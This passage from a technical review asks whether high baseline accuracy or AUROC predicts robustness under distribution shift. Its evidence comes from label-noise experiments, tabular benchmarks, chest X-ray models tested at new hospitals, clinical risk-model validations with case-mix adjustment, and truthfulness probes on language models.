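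A weak correlation between models' scores on the original and new data is an equally uncertain sign of a good benchmark, because a noisy test set can also produce one. Camelyon17 shows no clear linear trend, but its small number of slides may account for part of the scatter. When researchers suspect a specific shortcut, it is safer to measure how it relates to the label in both datasets, for instance by counting chest tubes among patients with and without a collapsed lung.

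### Wrong labels in the training data

Some falling patterns depend on the training data as well as the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples can turn a rising line into a falling one.

The first experiment used a coloured version of the MNIST digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below 5, and the colour was correlated with the label. The researchers corrupted some of the training labels and trained small networks until they fit every training image, including the wrongly labelled ones. The new test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, networks with higher baseline accuracy also had higher accuracy on the new data. With more label noise, higher baseline accuracy went with lower accuracy on the new data.

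They repeated this with satellite images, where the task was to recognise the kind of place shown. They started with a version of the data in which other researchers had linked region to label. They then added label noise with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Baseline and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Every image | Fall against each other |
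| Not noisy | Every image | Rise together |
| Noisy | Incomplete, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks | Rise together, less closely |

The spurious link between region and label did not reverse the trend without the noise. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the noise alone did not reverse it.

Their explanation is that to fit a wrong label, a network has to rely on something that sets that one example apart, so it gives weight to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights may do little harm on the original data, but if the shift moves many nuisance features at once, their small effects add up.

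Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Let n be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight, and let those weights have sizes between τ and M. The shift moves the features against the classifier by an average of at least γ, weighted by the size of the weights, with random variation of scale σ. If C is the highest score that any case receives, and C is at most nτγ, a case that the classifier labels positive gets the opposite label after the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

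Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

If all the nuisance weights equal 1, γ is 0.2, σ is 1 and C is 10, a classifier using 100 nuisance features reverses its prediction on at least 39% of the positively labelled cases. This rises to at least 89% with 200 features and at least 99.8% with 400.

In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with linear classifiers, a larger training set always raised baseline accuracy, but with label noise it lowered accuracy on the shifted data. At a constant rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, so a classifier that fits them all uses more nuisance features.

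The experiments show that the reversal can happen with real images, but the noise and the spurious link were both artificial, and a noise probability of 0.5 is very high. They don't show how often ordinary labelling errors have this effect. Still, they are a good reason for someone training a model on labels that may be unreliable to compare a few versions whose training stopped before they fit every example.

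### Changed inputs and changed relations in tables

For tabular data, such as census or hospital records, researchers have tried to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between input and label. For example, if a model that predicts income is applied to a region with more graduates, the inputs change. If it is applied to a region where the same occupation pays less, the relation changes. A model that fits the true relation more closely should usually stay better when only the inputs change, because the right answer for each person is the same. When the relation changes, a model that learned the old one more exactly may gain nothing from it.

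One can roughly estimate how much of a loss comes from changed inputs, and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, by reweighting the original cases until their inputs resemble the new ones. If accuracy falls from 85% to 82% after reweighting, and is 72% on the new data, changed inputs account for 3 points of the loss and the changed relation for 10. This method works only if the two sets of inputs overlap, because reweighting cannot create cases that the original data lack.

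*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of original and new data from eight tabular datasets. The most common shift was a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, although machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in the inputs. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. These findings give some reason to distrust baseline rankings on tabular data, but they don't measure how well those rankings hold after a shift.

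*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with a newer version of TabPFN. Both were more accurate on datasets where only the inputs had changed than on those where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN on both kinds, but by less when only the inputs had changed. The two kinds of change were tested on different datasets, so some of the difference may come from how hard each dataset is.

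Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting sepsis or voting, and reported a linear trend with a correlation of 0.81. This correlation pools all the tasks, so it could come largely from some tasks being easier than others. It doesn't show how well the baseline predicts within a single task.

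A third kind of change, in how common the positive cases are, gave the more useful result in Gardner and colleagues' data. Together with baseline accuracy, it explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. The loss for a well-tuned tree model ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.5 points, for predicting students' answers at other schools. The 15 tasks provide only 15 values of this change, so the 99% may not hold for new tasks.

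If much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in the share of positive cases, AUROC may fall far less. For example, a classifier that correctly labels 70% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones has an accuracy of 86% when 20% of cases are positive, but 80% when half are. If the cases within each class are otherwise the same, their scores don't change, so AUROC doesn't either. The accuracy losses in the tabular results may therefore overstate how much ranking ability the models lost.

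Gardner and colleagues expect almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, and in the share of each class.

### Are harmful shifts common in practice?

One argument for choosing models by their baseline is that benchmarks with reversed shortcuts are unrepresentative, since photos of cows rarely switch from pasture to desert. If most deployments bring slightly different patients, cameras or customers, and the old shortcuts keep most of their value, then a benchmark where baseline scores closely track scores on the new data represents deployment fairly, and the model with the best baseline is usually the right choice. Stanford HAI, while presenting the case against such benchmarks, grants that developers' reliance on benchmarks works well most of the time.

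The reply is plausible for routine changes, but we can't confirm it from the existing collections. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant loss, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often deployment brings no loss. Changed relations were the most common shift in Wang and colleagues' collection, but they could be rare among all deployments. The reply also matters less where a rare failure is very harmful. A hospital that uses a model to find untreated collapsed lungs will see patients without chest tubes every day, regardless of what happens in other deployments.

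To find out how common harmful shifts are, researchers would need to choose a sample of deployments before anyone knows how the models performed, then label cases from each. About 100 deployments would be enough to estimate the share with a falling pattern to within 10 percentage points. In each deployment, researchers would need to test models that differ in their reliance on likely shortcuts, since models that share a shortcut can produce a rising line under a harmful shift.

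Researchers could measure how much each model relies on a shortcut before deployment by editing the suspected feature, for example by removing the chest tube from an X-ray and recording how much the model's score changes. If the models with the largest changes also lost the most AUROC in deployment, the shortcut would be a likely cause. If they lost no more than other models with the same baseline AUROC, the shortcut probably still worked on the new data.

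## Evidence from medical models tested at new sites

Medicine has the longest record of models whose AUROC was measured both where they were built and elsewhere. A model's apparent AUROC is measured on the same patients used to build it. Internal validation tests the model on other patients from the same source, and external validation tests it on patients from another place or time. Many published baselines are apparent AUROCs, which overfitting inflates, so some of the reported loss would also appear with new patients at the original hospital.

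### Recognising the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested the networks on new X-rays from the two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana University's patient network.

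| Training data | Internal AUROC | AUROC at the other hospital | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network with the highest baseline AUROC also scored highest at Indiana, but its AUROC fell by 11.6 points there, compared with 2.5 and 4.6 for the other two. Three networks are too few to establish a trend. Indiana also had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each AUROC there is uncertain by seven or eight points in either direction.

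The baseline of 0.931 isn't comparable with the other two, because its test set mixes two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and about 1% of NIH's. In the mixed test set, roughly 73% of all positive-negative pairs combine a positive from Mount Sinai with a negative from NIH. Another 2% combine a positive from NIH with a negative from Mount Sinai, and in the remaining 25% both images come from the same hospital. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks the 73% correctly and ties on the 25%, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which doesn't use the content of the X-rays, and got 0.861.

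A network can easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it correctly classified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two, partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place to mark left and right. The jointly trained pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals. Its AUROC at Indiana, 0.815, is no lower than its AUROC within either training hospital, so the apparent loss of 11.6 points comes from pooling the hospitals in the baseline.

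Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
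| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Across these five networks, internal AUROC has a correlation of −0.96 with AUROC at Indiana. The confidence intervals at Indiana overlap, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but a spurious feature should produce a decline. It is rare for external AUROC to fall as internal AUROC rises, and it happened here because the researchers changed only how useful the hospital was for prediction.

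### Seven networks, four collections

Later results were more encouraging. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models at an outside hospital and found that they did about as well as radiologists or better, possibly because larger and better training sets had become available. But it measured how well yes-or-no predictions agreed with the correct labels, not AUROC. Comparing models with radiologists also doesn't show whether the models that were better at baseline lost less performance at the new hospital.

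*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports enough AUROCs to check whether a high baseline predicts a small loss. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network architectures on each of four public collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from Spain. They then tested every network on all four collections, which gave 28 baseline AUROCs and 84 external ones. Each AUROC is an average over six labels, including pneumonia, collapsed lung and "no finding".

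The average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.63. Across the 84 combinations, baseline AUROC correlates at 0.04 with external AUROC and at 0.38 with the loss. Calculating the loss by subtracting external AUROC from the baseline would by itself produce a correlation about as large as 0.38, so this figure is not evidence of a trade-off. The external AUROCs have nearly five times the variance of the baselines, and the formula of Goldsmith and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.42 for that ratio if baseline and external AUROC are uncorrelated.

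The next table gives the correlation between baseline and external AUROC separately for each pair of collections, with seven networks in each.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | – | −0.89 | −0.57 | +0.34 |
| MIMIC-CXR | −0.90 | – | −0.84 | −0.05 |
| ChestX-ray14 | +0.38 | −0.08 | – | −0.02 |
| PadChest | +0.82 | +0.45 | +0.35 | – |

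The strongest correlations across the seven networks, both positive and negative, mostly reflect how two related architectures, ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B, differ from the other five. These two had the lowest baselines on every collection. After training on MIMIC-CXR, they were the best two on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, but after training on PadChest, they were the worst two on CheXpert.

Networks with nearly equal baseline AUROCs could also have very different AUROCs at a new site. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, had baselines of 0.872 and 0.875 but scored 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so nobody can tell whether the architecture or chance caused the difference.

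The combination of training and test datasets predicted the loss better than baseline AUROC did. Networks trained on PadChest lost 12 points on average when tested on ChestX-ray14, while networks trained on ChestX-ray14 lost 39 points when tested on CheXpert.

These losses are suspiciously large, though. Many of the external AUROCs are close to 0.5, which would mean that almost nothing the networks learned about the diseases carried over. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) also tested NIH-trained networks on CheXpert, and the AUROC of its DenseNet-121 fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet161 fell from 0.921 to 0.516 between the same two sources. The two studies used different sets of findings, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap in external AUROC. Differences in image processing or in how the collections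 define their labels may have added to the loss.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.85, for accuracy on chest X-rays, probably because they tested many more models, including weaker ones.

### When AUROC rises

The 2026 study tested a second network, ViT-B/16, which fell from 0.844 to 0.803 at CheXpert. DenseNet-121 therefore started higher, stayed higher and lost slightly less, but this is a comparison of only two networks. On VinDr-CXR, another outside collection, both improved: DenseNet-121 from 0.829 to 0.893 and ViT-B/16 from 0.817 to 0.886. (The baselines differ from those for CheXpert because the collections share different findings with the NIH data.)

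A likely reason is that VinDr-CXR has cleaner labels, agreed by several readers, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Wrong labels lower AUROC even when the scores are good. Suppose a fraction u of the cases labelled positive and a fraction v of those labelled negative are truly positive, and that the errors are unrelated to the scores. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

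With a true AUROC of 0.90, u = 0.80 and v = 0.05, the measured AUROC is 0.80. If the model moved to a hospital with perfect labels, its AUROC would appear to rise to 0.90. A low baseline can therefore come from poor labels, and such a model may lose little or even gain at the new site.

The networks lost little AUROC at CheXpert, but they were still unsafe to use there with their old thresholds. DenseNet-121 still had an AUROC above 0.82 for edema, or fluid in the lungs. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, the share of edema cases that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

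### Reviews of paired results

Reviews of risk models cover far more sites than the X-ray studies. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) compiles 1,846 external validations of 556 models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. The median AUROC was 0.77 at development and 0.73 at validation. In about a fifth of the validations, AUROC was at least as high as at development.

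Wessler and colleagues had two clinicians judge how similar the new patients were to the original ones. The median loss of above-chance AUROC was 3.7% for closely related patients, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. The loss was also smaller when the validation appeared in the same article as the model, possibly because of selective reporting or more similar patients. The researchers did not test baseline AUROC as a factor, so we can't tell from their analysis whether models with a higher baseline lost more.

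Logistic EuroSCORE, a model in the review that estimates a patient's risk from heart surgery, had 94 external validations, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.90. Its baseline AUROC was the same every time, so it can't explain any of that variation, which came from differences between the validation studies.

Smaller reviews sometimes publish both the baseline and external AUROC for each model. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict whether the join made during stomach cancer surgery will leak. Six of these models had both AUROCs.

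| Baseline AUROC | External AUROC | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.930 | 0.820 | 11.0 |
| 0.925 | 0.871 | 5.4 |
| 0.900 | 0.780 | 12.0 |
| 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.2 |
| 0.760 | 0.741 | 1.9 |
| 0.750 | 0.723 | 2.7 |

Baseline AUROC correlates at 0.87 with external AUROC and at 0.84 with the loss (n = 6). Models with higher baselines tended to perform better at the new sites but also to lose more. If baseline and external AUROCs had the same spread, coupling would account for a correlation of only about 0.26 with the loss. But six models is a very small sample, and Pitman's test doesn't clearly show that the spread was narrower for external AUROC (t = 2.03, p ≈ 0.11).

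The six models also come from different studies with different patients, so the trend may not apply to several models tested at one hospital. Most of the baseline AUROCs were measured on the patients used to develop the models, where overfitting and luck are likely to inflate the highest scores most. Three of the six studies used patients from a single hospital, so their validations are a weaker test of performance at a new site.

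In *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 12 pairs for models that predict whether a broken bone will heal properly. Eight pairs used external validation and four used internal validation. AUROC fell by a mean of 5.2 points and a median of 2.3, with changes ranging from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 24.0. The mean loss is much higher than the median because two studies each lost more than 15 points, and together they account for more than 60% of the total loss across all 12 pairs.

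These summary figures don't show whether models with higher baselines lost more. The mean loss was 6.2 points in external validation and 3.0 in internal validation, so about half the loss can occur without a new site. With so few pairs, the difference between these means is uncertain.

Yin and colleagues also pooled AUROC over all the models at each stage, including those without paired results. The pooled AUROC was 0.88 for apparent performance, 0.72 for internal validation and 0.81 for external validation. Different models contributed to each figure, so the rise from internal to external validation does not show that models improve when they move to a new hospital, and measuring a loss requires paired results.

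### More similar patients, lower AUROC

AUROC can fall at a new site even if the model estimates every patient's risk perfectly. Suppose half the patients at the original hospital have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 50% risk. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.74. At a second hospital, half have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk. The overall heart attack rate is the same and the model's predictions are still exact, but its AUROC is only 0.62. Patients who have heart attacks now differ less from those who don't, and no model with the same information could do better.

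Researchers call the range of patients at a site its case-mix, which includes the correlations between risk factors. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) showed this by simulation in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*. They created populations of 100,000 people with two risk factors, where each standard deviation increase in either factor multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5. They varied only the correlation ρ between the two factors.

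| Correlation between the factors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.639 |
| −0.1 | 0.645 |
| 0.1 | 0.660 |
| 0.2 | 0.663 |
| 0.4 | 0.676 |

The model's score is the sum of the two factors, each multiplied by ln 1.5, so its standard deviation is

ln 1.5 × √(2 + 2ρ).

When two factors are positively correlated, people with a high value on one tend to have a high value on the other, so people's total risks spread further apart and are easier to rank. The effect reverses if one factor raises the risk and the other lowers it. In simulations of the second case, AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.603 as the correlation rose from −0.1 to 0.4.

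Tripling the standard deviation of a single factor had a larger effect, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80. A model built in the more varied population and tested in the other would therefore lose about 0.14 in AUROC, even though its estimate of each factor's effect would still be correct.

Case-mix can make high baselines coincide with large losses in a review. Suppose one team builds a model at the first hospital in the heart attack example, another team builds one at the second, and both models estimate every risk correctly. If both teams then validate their models on patients like those at the second hospital, the first model's AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.62 and the second's stays at 0.62. The model with the higher baseline loses 12 points only because its original patients were more varied. Case-mix can't create this difference between equally good models when they share the same original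 patients and the same new ones.

### A benchmark that allows for case-mix

To separate the effect of case-mix from a fault in the model, researchers can calculate the AUROC that the model would have at the new site if its predictions were correct. This is the model-based AUROC. Its calculation uses the predicted risks pᵢ of the new patients but not what happened to them:

model-based AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ),

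where both sums run over all ordered pairs of different patients. The term pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that patient i has the event and patient j doesn't. The value of cᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher predicted risk, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

If a model's AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.58 at a new site and its model-based AUROC there is 0.62, the change in case-mix accounts for 0.12 of the loss and errors in the model account for the other 0.04.

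Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied this method to 158 validations of 104 models. They tested the models on patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike because of the trials' entry rules. The table gives median AUROCs.

| Validations | At development | Model-based, new patients | Actual, new patients |
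|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Related patients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Distantly related patients | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Acute coronary syndrome models | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the overall loss to case-mix. The apparent share from the medians is two-thirds, or 8 points out of 12, but the columns don't cover exactly the same validations because not every model had a published baseline. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, nearly all of the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 came from case-mix, so the fall doesn't show that these models failed to transfer.

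Models had almost the same median baseline AUROC whether the new patients were related or distantly related, but the median AUROC after the move was 0.67 for related patients and 0.62 for distantly related ones. Baseline AUROC therefore did not predict this difference. Most of the difference remained after adjustment for case-mix, since the model-based AUROCs differed by only 0.01.

A weakness of the benchmark is that it depends on the model's own risk estimates. Suppose a model gives half the new patients a risk of 10% and the other half 50%, but the true risks are 20% and 40%. The model-based AUROC is 0.74 and the actual one is 0.62, so the method attributes a shortfall of 12 points to faults in the model. But the model still puts the patients in the best possible order, and refitting it to the new data wouldn't raise its AUROC. Its only fault is that its estimates are too extreme, which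 Gulati and colleagues found was common. The median calibration slope was 0.64, and a slope below 1 means that estimates are too extreme. Some of the loss that they attribute to faulty models may therefore be unavoidable with the same risk factors. Comparing the old model with a refitted one would help to show how much.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built a diabetes model on 15,685 people from a US health survey and tested it on nearly 1.29 million people from a telephone survey. AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717. Within the telephone survey, it was lowest in the oldest group, at 0.607 for people aged 60 or over, compared with 0.728 for those aged 40 to 59 and 0.742 for those aged 18 to 39.

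Pall and colleagues interpret the low AUROC for older people as severe bias. It could also arise if older people's risks are more alike, making them harder to rank with the model's eight risk factors, none of which comes from a blood test. The narrower range of ages within each group may contribute, since age was the most important factor in the model, but it can't be the whole explanation because the youngest group also covers a limited range and had the highest AUROC. Calculating the model-based AUROC for each age group, and refitting the model within each, would show how much of the 13.5-point gap a better model could close.

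## Evidence from classifiers that read truthfulness inside language models

Language models are a useful test case because a researcher can change only the wording of a statement and still know whether it is true. When a medical model moves to a new hospital, by contrast, the patients, equipment and labels can all change at once. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations carry information about truth. Haller and colleagues measured how quickly this separation weakens as the wording becomes less ordinary.

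### Three methods and one measure of distance

They compared three methods. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations at a statement's last token (a word or part of a word). The non-linear probe is a small neural network on the same activations. The third method, P(True), uses the model's output. The prompt contains six worked examples and a question about whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)).

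For the two activation probes, the team tried several layers of each language model and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the original statements, which slightly favours the baseline. They trained a new probe for each altered version of a dataset, so a fall in AUROC means that true and false statements have become harder to separate, not just that an old boundary is in the wrong place.

The ten language models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The four datasets were MMLU; True-False, which contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals; TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; and OpenBookQA, which needs more reasoning than True-False. For the three question datasets, the team joined each question to one of its possible answers. Some perturbations varied in strength, from one typo to five, and from stray punctuation every 25 characters to every 5.

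For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity stands in for distance from the training data because developers rarely publish those data. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. OLMo's training data are public, so the team could count how often six-token sequences from each version of True-False occur in them. Versions with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

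### Slopes across models

On True-False, all three methods start with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The degradation slopes are −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). The perplexities are the same for all three methods, so the different slopes mean that methods with similarly high baselines lose AUROC at different rates here.

The next table gives the slopes for all ten models on two of the datasets.

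| Model | True-False, non-linear | MMLU, non-linear | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 | −0.08 | +0.45 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |
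| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.40 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.49 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 | −0.70 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.08 |

With the non-linear probe on True-False, Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest slope and Gemma-3 4B the flattest. But a model's slope on one dataset is a poor predictor of its slope on another. Across the models other than the 70B, the non-linear probe's slopes on True-False and MMLU have a correlation of only 0.07.

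For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slopes and their standard errors round to 0.00 on every dataset. These flat slopes may not show robustness, because a probe that never did better than chance would give the same result.

Haller and colleagues give baseline AUROCs for only four of the models, all from the Llama family and all on True-False, so the correlation between baseline and slope can't be calculated across all ten models. The 3B, 8B and 70B models have baselines of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. Across these three, the non-linear slope steepens overall, from −0.45 to −0.43 to −1.53, while the P(True) slope flattens from −0.71 to −0.64 to −0.37. Three models are too few to establish a trend for either method.

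The fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, starts at an AUROC of 0.59. Haller and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC has little room to fall, which would make its slope look flat. This explanation fits P(True), where the model's slope is −0.12, but not the non-linear probe, where its slope is −0.71, steeper than for the 3B and 8B models. A probe that started at 0.59 could hardly fall that fast, so 0.59 is almost certainly the baseline for P(True). If the non-linear comparison includes the 1B model, the only evidence that size reduces robustness comes from the 70B model.

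The team also looked at only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly on the standard benchmark. AUROC is higher on these questions but falls about as fast. The slope is −0.67 for both the non-linear probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 on all the questions. Haller and colleagues conclude that a correct answer doesn't imply a robust representation. The slightly steeper slopes could come from how the questions were selected, though. The model answered them in their original wording, so any luck in those answers would raise the baseline AUROC without carrying over to the altered versions.

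### What a unit of perplexity is worth

The slope of AUROC against perplexity depends heavily on how perplexity is scaled. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for two models when typos triple the perplexity of a text. Perplexity rises from 20 to 60 for the first model and from 5 to 15 for the second. The slopes are −0.005 and −0.02 per unit of perplexity, so the second model looks four times as fragile. With the natural logarithm of perplexity, both slopes would be about −0.18.

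Larger models usually have lower perplexity on text. If their perplexities also span a narrower range, they could look less robust than they are. P(True) gives a partial check, because a model's perplexities don't depend on how its judgement is read, so a narrower range would steepen all its slopes by the same factor. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B on True-False, the non-linear slope becomes 3.6 times as steep, but the P(True) slope becomes about 40% flatter. A narrower range therefore can't fully explain the 70B model's steep non-linear slope, although it may exaggerate the steepness.

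Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but several are below −1. With one predictor, a fully standardised slope can't be below −1 because it equals the correlation coefficient. They must have used some other scaling, and it may differ between analyses, so slopes from different parts of the study can't safely be compared. For the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the MMLU slope is −1.76 in the comparison of datasets and −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions.

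Some changes also lower AUROC with little or no rise in perplexity. Translation into French or Spanish barely raised perplexity on True-False, but it lowered AUROC more, relative to the rise in perplexity, than the other changes did. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the activation probes, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True).

### Fifty-seven subjects

The best data on baseline AUROC and slope come from the 57 MMLU subjects, all tested with the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. In their scatter plot of these subjects, Haller and colleagues single out sociology and marketing as robust and high-school world history as fragile.

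| Subject | Baseline AUROC | Slope | Original perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 |
| World religions | 0.87 | −0.70 | 15.8 |
| High-school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 15.2 |
| College mathematics | 0.52 | −0.19 | 6.5 |

Sociology fits the description of a subject with a high AUROC and a flat slope. Marketing has the highest AUROC of any subject, but its slope of −0.79 is exactly average. Virology and college mathematics have very flat slopes because their AUROCs start close to chance.

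In Haller and colleagues' data on 57 subjects, those with higher baseline AUROC tend to lose AUROC faster. The paper doesn't report the correlation between baseline AUROC and slope, but its figures give −0.40 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to −0.16). Very long questions don't explain this, since the correlation is −0.43 without the five subjects with the longest questions. Benchmark accuracy correlates less strongly with the slope (−0.27).

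Original perplexity correlates with the slope at +0.56, so subjects with more ordinary wording lose AUROC faster. Haller and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that more training text on a subject may do little to improve robustness. But the units of perplexity could produce the same pattern. If a typo raises perplexity by a fixed percentage, it adds fewer units to a text that starts at 5 than to one that starts at 15.

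A simple rule takes account of both the units and the room to fall. Suppose every subject loses the same share of its above-chance AUROC whenever its perplexity rises by the same percentage. The steepness of its slope should then be proportional to

(baseline AUROC − 0.5) / original perplexity.

Across the 57 subjects, this ratio has a correlation of 0.90 with steepness and accounts for about 80% of its variation, so most of the apparent differences in robustness between subjects follow from their baselines. Some real differences remain. A line fitted to the ratio predicts a slope of −1.50 for world history, where the actual slope is −2.04, and −1.01 for marketing, where it is −0.79. Chance variation in the baseline also adds to the correlation, because the original statements are one of the points that determine each slope.

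### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested more natural changes in wording. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Another language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language.

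They trained linear probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions. Without retraining, they tested the probes on all four versions of the other 100 questions and on questions from two other exam collections, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA. Unlike Haller and colleagues' design, this shows whether an already trained probe still works when the questions change.

| Model | Textbook (baseline) | Other three styles, average | MMLU-medical | MedMCQA |
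|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.670 | 0.585 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.683 | 0.614 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.603 |
| Correlation of baseline with loss | | +0.94 | −0.84 | about 0 |

The four models keep the same order in every column, so the one with the highest baseline is also the best in each. But models with higher baselines lose more AUROC when the style changes, less on MMLU-medical, and about the same on MedMCQA. Each textbook AUROC is uncertain by about ±6 points, nearly as much as the whole range of baselines, so none of these correlations is reliable by itself.

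The first correlation also depends on how the researchers chose the layer. For the figures in the table, they used the test results to pick the best layer for each style. Someone with only textbook data would have to pick one layer in advance, which raises the average loss from a change of style to 16 points (17.7 for Gemma-2-2B, 16.2 for Gemma-3-4B and 14.8 for Llama-3-8B). Gemma-2-2B, which has the lowest baseline of the three, now loses the most.

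A change of medical specialty lowered AUROC much less. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others, and AUROC fell by 3 points on average.

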